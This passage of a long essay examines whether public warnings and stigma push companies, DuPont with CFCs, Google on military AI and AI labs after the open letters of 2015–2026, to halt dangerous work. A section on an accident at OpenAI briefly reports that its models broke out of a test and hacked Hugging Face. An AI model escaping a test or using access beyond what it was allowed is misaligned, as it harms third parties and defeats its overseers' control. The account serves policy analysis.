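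Johnson Wax, a DuPont customer, didn't wait and announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other large consumer companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC spray cans, and federal agencies proposed to phase out most of them. The warning changed what companies did within about a year, mainly because shoppers were worried and other propellants were available.

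After American producers cut back on CFCs for spray cans, European producers kept selling them, and the Americans lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market. By the mid-1980s, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the earlier fall. DuPont had also stopped funding its research on substitutes, because customers wouldn't pay more for them while CFCs were on sale. The scientific case against CFCs seemed weaker by then too, since newer reports had lowered the expected ozone loss from 10–15 percent to 2–4 percent.

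In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, far larger than anyone had predicted. The next year DuPont's own scientists calculated that growing production of chlorofluorocarbons would cause significant ozone loss, and in September 1986 DuPont came out in support of international limits. In its *DuPont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon/Ozone/Greenhouse Issues* (1986), the company estimated that it could sell substitutes in volume within about five years if it had a market or legal reason to.

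Maxwell and Briscoe think profit did much to bring about this change. CFCs had become a poor business. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies knew how to make them, but nobody would buy them until governments restricted the cheaper CFCs everywhere. DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that set out to halve CFC production, partly because it feared stricter American rules. It also wanted assurance that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage.

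DuPont gave a different account. On 4 March 1988 its chairman still told US senators in a letter that the evidence did not point to a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions" (quoted in Greenpeace's *Du Pont*). Later that month an international panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. One of its executives told Congress that nobody had discussed money that week. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe point out that the company had settled on substitutes two years earlier. Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, found that the management had been consistent throughout, so new managers with different values don't explain the change either.

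The halt has lasted. Governments later tightened the Montreal Protocol into a complete phase-out, and it has ended 99 percent of the world's production of ozone-destroying chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). Molina and Rowland's warning was essential, since without it hardly anyone would have been looking for the damage. But the largest producer did not give up the product until 14 years after the warning, when potentially catastrophic damage to the ozone layer had become visible and governments had agreed to a binding treaty.

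DuPont's example suggests that a company can help bring about a real halt even when it asks for rules that suit it. An AI company that was ahead in safety might similarly gain from a law that shut out less careful rivals. However, DuPont could sell another gas that cooled refrigerators just as well, while a company that gave up AGI would have no equally good substitute.

### Project Maven

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse video from drones. The following spring, more than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build warfare technology. They made a business case as well as a moral one, predicting that the work would irreparably damage Google's brand and "its ability to compete for talent" (reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development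 of machine-learning software*). They also argued that Microsoft and Amazon's involvement in such work did not make it any less risky for Google, because Google reached into the lives of billions of people and had the motto "Don't Be Evil" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2018).

More than a dozen employees resigned, according to a report cited by Asaro, one of the academics who publicly supported them. In June 2018 Google announced it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles, promising not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. That autumn it stopped bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying the work might conflict with the new principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications.

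Staff pressure is the best explanation for the decision on Maven, since no law required it and customers had not left. But Google gave up very little. Its head of cloud computing had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, when the parent company's annual revenue exceeded $100 billion. *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons* reported that the company had also reserved the right to work with the military in other areas. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir.

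### Google's return to military work

The pledge lasted six years and eight months, until Google deleted the passage on weapons in February 2025, as Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote a blog post that explained the change by citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". The staff had already been losing influence. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at DeepMind, about 5 percent of the laboratory, had asked Google to end its military contracts. Months later Google had taken no decisive action, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*.

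Google then expanded its military work quickly. IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the Pentagon launched a platform giving all its personnel access to Google's Gemini models. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use those models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". More than 600 employees had asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse, and over 20 directors and vice presidents signed the request openly. He signed the contract the same day. It states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But lawyers quoted in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* consider this wording unenforceable, and Google gave up any right to veto lawful operations.

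Changes inside Google may explain why 4,000 signatures worked in 2018 when 600, and later about 1,000, did not in 2026. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former engineer who resigned over Maven said that layoffs had weakened the staff and that, after Maven, Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists and the social network on which people had organised. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the contract. A company can thus prevent the kind of cascade Granovetter describes by making refusals harder to see, without changing anyone's mind.

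Competition had changed as well. By 2026 Google could point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms. Only Anthropic had insisted on binding limits, and the Pentagon punished it by telling the armed forces and their contractors to stop using its products. In the two-company game, disapproval adds a penalty for going ahead, but here the government penalized the company that held back.

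Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can stick to a limit at some expense while its rivals give in. Disapproval also had some effect on OpenAI, which signed its own Pentagon deal in February. After staff protests, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation, Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it, though OpenAI kept the contract.

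The 2018 revolt made some Pentagon officials hesitate to rely on Google in case it backed out again, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) by Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned in June. Turner also notes that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract because of a company ethics review. A reputation for giving in to staff can therefore lose a company business years later, although it didn't prevent the much larger deal.

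### Facial recognition

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial face-analysis software, in February 2018. They tested how accurately products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ identified gender in photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. None of the products misclassified more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but the worst misclassified 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women.

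A follow-up study by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini included a comparison group, which is rare in this subject. By August 2018 all three companies named in the original audit had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, neither of which the audit had named, still misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 percent of those women. Public criticism probably made the three companies act sooner, but critics were asking only for more accurate products, which are also easier to sell.

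Persuading companies to stop selling a product was much harder. In the spring of 2019 dozens of AI researchers, Bengio among them, publicly asked Amazon to stop selling its Rekognition software to police. Amazon disputed the research and kept selling. Amazon changed course only in June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. Within four days IBM said it would leave the general facial recognition business, Amazon paused police use for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to American police until Congress passed a law on the subject. The researchers had supplied the reasons for these changes, but two weeks of mass protest did more to bring them about than expert criticism had done in over a year.

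Two of the three halts have held up fairly well. Amazon extended its pause in 2021 without an end date. When it emerged in January 2024 that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition, Amazon denied having relaxed the pause, which it said covered police use of face matching in criminal investigations. Microsoft went further in 2024 and barred American police from using its OpenAI service for facial recognition. IBM's position is less clear. In 2023 it won a British government contract worth about £55 million for a biometrics system that was to include face matching. IBM said the contract was consistent with its promise because the system was not for mass surveillance.

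No national law forced the companies to stop selling to the police, so concern for their reputations is the most likely explanation. They also had little to lose financially, because police sales were a tiny part of their income. The halts lasted, but police forces could still buy the technology from specialists such as Clearview AI, which had no other customers who might object. A pause by the most respectable AI companies would have roughly the same result if less respectable ones carried on.

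### Pay and retention at AI companies

If disapproval of AGI work hurt AI companies, they might have trouble hiring and keeping people, or might have to pay them more. Pay has risen. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that top pay reached about $500,000 in 2017 and more than $700,000 around 2023, and that OpenAI has since given retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

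These sums are poor evidence of stigma. Schneider and colleagues found that work people consider immoral pays more. But work that very few people can do also pays more, and only a small group knows how to train the most capable models. Anthropic refused to match Meta's offers, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war*, and still kept more of its staff than Meta did.

The table's retention figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire, as reported in TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, and cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023. The hiring ratios come from the data company Zeki, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, and cover only researchers and advanced engineers.

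| Company | Hires still there after two years | People hired for each one who left |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (mid-2026), down from 12 (2023) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

All four companies were gaining staff. Zeki found that Anthropic's research and engineering workforce had grown by about 152 percent a year and OpenAI's by 97 percent, despite Hinton's departure from Google and the public warnings about extinction.

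Departures from DeepMind gave little reason to expect a slowdown, since 60 percent of the researchers and engineers who left in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Five current and former employees told Nolan that colleagues were leaving because of cash, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration at Google's position in the race. Some researchers also disliked new limits on publishing their work, but fear of AGI was not among the reasons given.

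Having worked on safety doesn't necessarily keep people away either. In the summer of 2026 Lilian Weng, who once led OpenAI's safety teams, left Thinking Machines, a startup she co-founded. Days later she was reported to be returning to OpenAI to work on automated AI research, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

Hiring figures for Anthropic suggest that disapproval may influence where people build AGI more than whether they build it. SignalFire (2025) found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse; for DeepMind, the ratio was almost eleven to one. SignalFire attributes this partly to Anthropic being the fashionable new startup, and the rising value of its shares must have helped. But Anthropic also had a reputation for safety, and researchers with moral doubts could go there without giving up the work or the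 salary. A warning directed at every AGI developer would take away that comfortable alternative, and these figures can't show how many researchers would then leave the field.

### Staff who refused

Turner tried to make refusal more effective by seeking it from people Google could not easily replace. He judged that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers left, but might listen to ten such people, or even one. He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a 2018 pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to oppose the Pentagon deal.

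Turner chose not to rely on a larger group of senior people. He reasoned that management could offer a few of them a $15 million bonus to stay, and that the others, unsure who was still committed, would then give up too. This would be Granovetter's reverse bandwagon, with the employer paying the first people to drop out.

Dean did sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, breaking with Google's official silence. But Google made its own deal, and Turner infers from its weak terms that Dean never threatened to resign. Dean left in August 2026 with a group of senior researchers who were launching a startup. Turner praised him for honouring the pledge but acknowledged that no public evidence connects his departure with the deal.

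Outside experts did even less, by Turner's account. At a conference on safe AI in Paris in February 2026, he asked Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, to speak up for Anthropic's limits. Bengio's office declined. Russell agreed to seek a statement from the association that ran the conference, and almost everyone in the hall raised a hand in favour, but the association never held the promised vote of its members. Five months earlier, Russell, Bengio and Hinton had all signed an international call to ban autonomous weapons. Turner suspects that fear of the Trump administration kept people quiet. He can't know what they did in private, and they might describe events differently. Still, his account illustrates how much easier it is to sign a general warning than to oppose a particular decision by a powerful government.

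By July, Turner knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, a director in charge of Android security who complained that Google's management had "lost its moral compass". Two more DeepMind researchers, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, resigned in October. Liguori told the BBC, in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), that her contract in principle barred her for life from criticising Google. Such clauses stop departing staff from explaining their reasons to colleagues who might have followed them.

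Little systematic evidence exists on how people who stay justify their work, but the interviews contain some familiar reasons. One DeepMind employee described colleagues who thought it was pointless to fight such a big company. Another expected people early in their careers to replace those who left. Managers had assured Turner for weeks that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would never sign the contract. Hassabis has defended having a seat at the table as a way to influence what Google does. Turner replies that if having that seat could not secure a single binding clause in this contract, it is hard to imagine when it would. All these reasons concern military work, and people who build AGI may have others, such as the hope of curing disease.

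### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

The most powerful staff protest at an AI company was in favour of its chief executive. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three days later most of the staff signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal as a board member and now publicly regretted it. By 22 November Altman had returned and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board.

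The staff won in days because the company would have been worth little without them. The board had full legal authority over OpenAI and a duty to put humanity's interests before investors', but it still gave in. The same people could presumably have stopped a more capable model just as quickly by refusing to build it.

But the OpenAI employees' threat to leave was unusually easy to make. Microsoft had offered all of them jobs at the same pay, so they could have quickly resumed the same work there. Altman's return also protected a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The list of names was public and grew by the hour, and some employees later told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign. Staff who threatened to leave because they thought nobody should build AGI would have no similar job offer, and their shares would be worth far less if they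 succeeded.

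## What AI developers did after the warnings of 2015 to 2025

More than a thousand researchers and executives publicly asked OpenAI and its rivals to stop training larger models for six months, eight months before OpenAI's staff forced the board to take Altman back. Earlier open letters about advanced AI had asked for much less.

### Research and shared principles

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signers recommended more research on making AI systems do what people want. They didn't ask anyone to slow down, and they thought AI might help end disease and poverty. The first signers, just over 70 according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), included all three founders of DeepMind. Hinton,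 Bengio, LeCun, Sutskever, Musk and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also signed.

Developers did roughly what the signers wanted. Musk gave $10 million for research grants, and in 2016 researchers from Google and OpenAI helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned general worries about AI into problems engineers could work on. Developers also kept making AI more capable, and within a year of signing, Musk and Sutskever had helped found OpenAI.

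The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles that researchers agreed on at a meeting in Asilomar that year. Under these principles, teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, AI systems that improve themselves should be subject to strict controls, and superintelligence should be developed only "for the benefit of all humanity". About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers signed, including Hassabis and Sutskever. The principles contain no tests or deadlines, so it would be hard to show that a signer had broken one.

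In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI made a more definite promise to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, and to help it instead. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a project qualified, and a year later it created a for-profit arm to raise money for larger models.

### The request for a six-month pause

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model available, in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published later that month, asked all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" "for at least 6 months". The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every major developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. During the pause, developers would write shared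 safety rules for outside experts to audit, and could continue other AI research.

More than 27,000 people had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause by early May, including Bengio, Musk and Stuart Russell. Three DeepMind researchers signed, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says the organisers believed that the companies would like to pause but felt pressure from competitors, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve this pressure. But none of the three leading companies publicly offered to pause if the others did.

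Altman told an audience at MIT in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He thought the signers had missed most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. But he agreed with parts of their argument, according to Business Insider, and pointed out that OpenAI had studied GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it.

Altman was describing plans OpenAI already had. That month he also said that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways, according to BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023). OpenAI may therefore have kept to the terms of the pause for six months without changing its plans. It also continued to build on GPT-4, work that Altman acknowledged raised safety issues too, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5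 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*.

Google clearly did what the signers had asked it not to do. In May 2023, in the middle of the proposed pause, it announced that it was training a new model called Gemini. The table compares the computing power used to train GPT-4 and later models, based on estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training computation (GPT-4 = 1) |
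|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | November 2023 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | February 2024 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | March 2024 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 1.8 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 22 |

Epoch inferred several of these figures from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of about two on average, so the small differences between them mean little. Computing power, which the organisers had suggested using, is also an imperfect measure of what the signers were worried about. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 on most of the tests Anthropic published, but it apparently took less computation to train, so Anthropic could have trained it without breaking the pause.

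The largest model in the table came from X.AI, a company founded by Elon Musk, who signed the letter. He had set up the company several weeks before signing and had reportedly bought thousands of processors, according to Dawn's *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company* (2023). He launched it publicly in July, before the six-month pause requested in the letter would have ended. *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) reported that most of its 12 founding team members had worked at Google or DeepMind. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the rival company Inflection AI, told Metz and McBride that he looked "a little bit askance" at someone who signed a call for a pause while speeding up his own work. X.AI's Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated had taken more than 10^26 operations to train.

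Musk may have sincerely feared AI, but a pause would also have held back the companies he wanted to catch, so his signature is weak evidence that he would have accepted a limit on his own company.

The letter also prompted opponents to organise. In July 2023 more than 1,370 people signed a reply from BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, which denied that AI was an existential threat. Researchers who wanted to keep working could now cite a list of signatories too. *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’* (Taylor, 2023) reported that BCS also called the pause unrealistic and thought it would help bad actors.

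### Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement

Hinton, the field's most famous dissenter, did not sign the pause letter. He resigned from Google that spring, aged 75, and told the New York Times on 1 May that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He did not ask colleagues to follow him, and soon added that Google had acted responsibly. He said that part of him regretted his life's work, but that he consoled himself with the usual excuse, the replacement argument that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. Google announced on 10 May that it was training Gemini.

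On 30 May 2023 hundreds of experts signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which says in one sentence that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed, along with Hinton, Bengio, Sutskever and two co-founders of xAI. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

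The organisers wrote that they wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the danger seriously. They succeeded, but the signatures also made it common knowledge that the heads of the three leading companies were worried and would keep developing AI anyway. A researcher at OpenAI could now talk about extinction without seeming eccentric, but had no more reason than before to expect colleagues to stop.

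The signers had not told developers how to respond. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways to control superintelligence, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. Sutskever led the team with fellow safety researcher Jan Leike. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, according to PBS's *OpenAI establishes safety committee as new artificial intelligence model begins training*. Leike complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". That month, a year after its chief executive had signed the statement, OpenAI (2024) announced that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model".

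### Asking for the right to speak

The next warning came from people who had worked inside the companies. In June 2024 Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to make four promises:

- to drop any agreement that stops people from criticising the company over risks;
- to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body;
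- to support open criticism that does not reveal trade secrets;
- not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Eleven of the 13 signers were current or former OpenAI employees. The four who still worked there all signed anonymously, which suggests they had little trust that the company would welcome criticism. The signers' request would not have slowed AGI development, but it might have helped staff learn how many colleagues shared their doubts.

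OpenAI had already conceded one point. Journalists revealed in May that departing employees could lose shares they had earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. According to TechRepublic, more than two weeks before the letter appeared, Altman wrote that he was "embarrassed" and promised to change the terms. The press therefore deserves more credit than the signers. Not all other companies seem to have followed, since Sofia Liguori described a lifelong ban on criticising Google when she left DeepMind in 2026.

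Several former employees then turned to public officials, and they had more success with officials who could take OpenAI to court than with the company itself. William Saunders, one of the named signers, told a Senate committee that he had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI by itself. In his written testimony, Saunders (2024) asked for independent oversight and mandatory disclosure. In April 2025, nine former OpenAI employees and more than 20 other experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from removing its nonprofit's control of the company (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI dropped that part of its plan in May, after talks with both attorneys general. In September, California passed a law protecting employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks.

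### The call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, signed by some of the same researchers, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would proceed "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the pause, the prohibition would have no fixed length, and a company could not end it merely by deciding that its own safeguards were good enough.

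Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a call to ban the development of superintelligence, along with five Nobel laureates, a retired head of the American armed forces and the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). More than 130,000 people had signed by September 2026. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, had written to the heads of all the major American developers but did not expect them to sign. In Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, he said he sympathised with them because they felt unable to stop while others continued. He wanted to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the American government stepped in. This resembles Benson-Tilsen's idea, but Tegmark expected the stigma to work through law.

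Critics of the statement objected that its signers had not explained how a prohibition would work. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a show of agreement can motivate people to work out the details. In the same newsletter, the center reported that Anthropic was expanding its computing capacity to as many as a million Google chips, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. In November Microsoft formed a team to pursue what it called humanist superintelligence, led by Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had signed both the 2015 letter and the extinction statement. He said he wanted systems that stay limited and under human control, a goal every other developer would also claim.

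### Summits, institutes and a reporting rule

Tegmark never expected the 2023 letter to produce an immediate pause. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that his main goal was to "legitimize" a worry that people kept to themselves for fear of being called scaremongers. He thought the letter was a great success by that measure, and pointed to hearings in the US Senate and a coming summit in Britain.

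The British government announced the summit a week after the extinction statement. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to test new models. The timing suggests that the warnings helped prompt these steps, but ChatGPT was already widely used by then, and governments would have had to discuss AI anyway. The institutes also depended on the companies' cooperation and could not block a release.

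The American government went a little further in October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before xAI released Grok-3. At the Paris AI summit that February, Vice President Vance told the other governments that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the United States dropped the word from the name of its own.

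### Promises to stop at a threshold

The companies' own promises came closest to what the pause letter's signers had wanted. Anthropic published the first detailed promise in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies meeting in Seoul promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

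Under such a promise, the company names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it during training and before release. If the model has the ability, or the company can't rule it out, the company must add specified safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers and stronger protection against theft. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company must wait. OpenAI's first version, for example, barred the company from selling a model that still posed a "high" risk after safeguards, and from further developing one that posed a "critical" risk.

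These promises changed some conduct. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon. But days earlier the company had relaxed its security standard, which no longer covered certain employees with privileged access. By the end of 2025, no leading company had announced that it had stopped training a model because of a threshold. Their safeguards may always have been ready in time, but the companies also chose the tests, interpreted the results and could rewrite the rules.

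OpenAI and Anthropic both rewrote their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to lower its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announced the change and judged that the overall risk would not rise much. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short. It would now consider a delay if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic stopping while competitors went ahead would not help anyone.

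Anthropic had replaced something like Bicchieri's moral rule, which holds regardless of what others do, with a promise that depended on its rivals' behavior. Such a promise could still support a joint pause if each company could see that the others were holding back. But when every company may relax its rules after a rival does, one careless developer can lead them all to do so. Competition created the pressure to revise the rules years after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the extinction statement, so their agreement about the danger did not prevent it.

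### Failure or preparation

Google trained Gemini through the proposed pause, training runs have grown since, and the signers who led companies kept developing AI. All of this could be cited as evidence that the warnings failed. The clearest changes companies made, such as extra safeguards and better terms for departing staff, did not require any of them to stop pursuing AGI.

Tegmark's defenders reply that a warning must first make it safe to speak. In 2013 DeepMind's first safety researcher feared for his career. Ten years later the heads of three leading companies signed a statement that used the word "extinction". In January 2026 Hassabis and Amodei both said they would prefer to slow down if rivals did too, and later that year more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for tools to slow automated AI research. It is easier to imagine those employees signing after the 2023 statement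 than before it.

But AI also became far more capable in those years, and employees may have been reacting to the models they were building, in which case the later calls would have come even without the earlier letters. The extinction statement could even have delayed those calls by showing worried researchers that they could share the fear and still keep their jobs.

Private messages from before and after each letter would help to separate these explanations. If the letters mattered, employees should have begun raising doubts with colleagues soon after one appeared, even in months without a striking new model. If the models mattered more, the doubts should have followed releases and internal test results. Researchers could also compare teams that worked on similar models but differed in whether a respected senior member had signed in 2023. More signatures in 2026 from the teams with an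 early signer would support Tegmark, especially if their members had been no more worried than others beforehand. That evidence would still show only what people were willing to say. To show that the warnings had helped bring about restraint, someone would have to find a training run that a company delayed because its staff had become willing to object.

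## The call for a slower pace from inside the AI companies in 2026

OpenAI interrupted the training of a model in the summer of 2026 because of an accident, not because its staff objected. By then one of its rivals had already asked for a way to slow the whole industry down. Earlier requests of this kind had come mainly from academics, campaigners and former employees, but in 2026 the people building the most capable models began to make them.

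### Anthropic asks for a brake

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June. In it, Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark described how much of Anthropic's work AI systems were doing. By May, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, up from a few percent before February 2025. Favaro and Clark thought AI systems might eventually design and train their own successors, which could bring great benefits but also make it easier for people to lose control. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced AI work while safety research and society caught up. On CNN that evening, Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz (2026).

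Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Favaro and Clark explained that this would be hard because well-funded companies in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, after agreeing on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would decide. A training run is also far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a company that secretly carried on could take the lead. Favaro and Clark accepted that Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but thought this would mostly change which company was in front. Fermi and Rabi had proposed a similar conditional pledge in 1949, but they could expect other countries to detect a hydrogen bomb test.

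As Fortune (2026) pointed out, Anthropic made this offer while preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic would have to give up nothing unless its rivals accepted. The offer was still more than any of the three leading companies had offered in 2023.

### An accident at OpenAI

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He had been a leading advocate of moving fast, but he told a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to protect itself. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development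 slow down?* reports that OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for just over two weeks. Its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in mid-September.

This was a real change in conduct, and OpenAI made it without waiting for its rivals. But Altman had signed the extinction statement three years earlier and kept training more capable models. A failure in his own company's systems made him stop for about a fortnight. DuPont likewise supported limits on CFCs only after scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer. The earlier warnings may still have affected how OpenAI's managers interpreted the failure. People who have heard for years that AI agents might do things nobody asked for are less likely to dismiss such behaviour as an ordinary software fault.

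### What more than a thousand employees signed

A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They argued that society "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the means to slow everyone at once. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

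The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, but they did not call on any company to slow down now, name a level of AI ability at which a slowdown should begin, or promise to do or refuse anything themselves. They mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence. Someone who wanted to build AGI as soon as possible, but with a way to slow down in an emergency, could have signed without contradicting themselves.

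A first-day copy of the list of *Pacing the Frontier* signers has 1,134 entries. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, gave a higher figure a day later, and the blogger Simon Willison counted 1,324 by early August. The total eventually reached 1,386. The signers included Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon, and John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines. The capabilities researcher in Benson-Tilsen's argument dismisses critics as outsiders who do not understand AI, but could hardly dismiss these people that way.

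Support varied considerably between companies. The first-day signers included 533 people at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Even if all the Google signers had worked at DeepMind, they would have made up only about 5 percent of the laboratory, which had roughly 4,000 people in 2024. An Anthropic researcher who read the list would learn that many colleagues shared their worry, but a DeepMind researcher would see much less evidence of this at their own lab.

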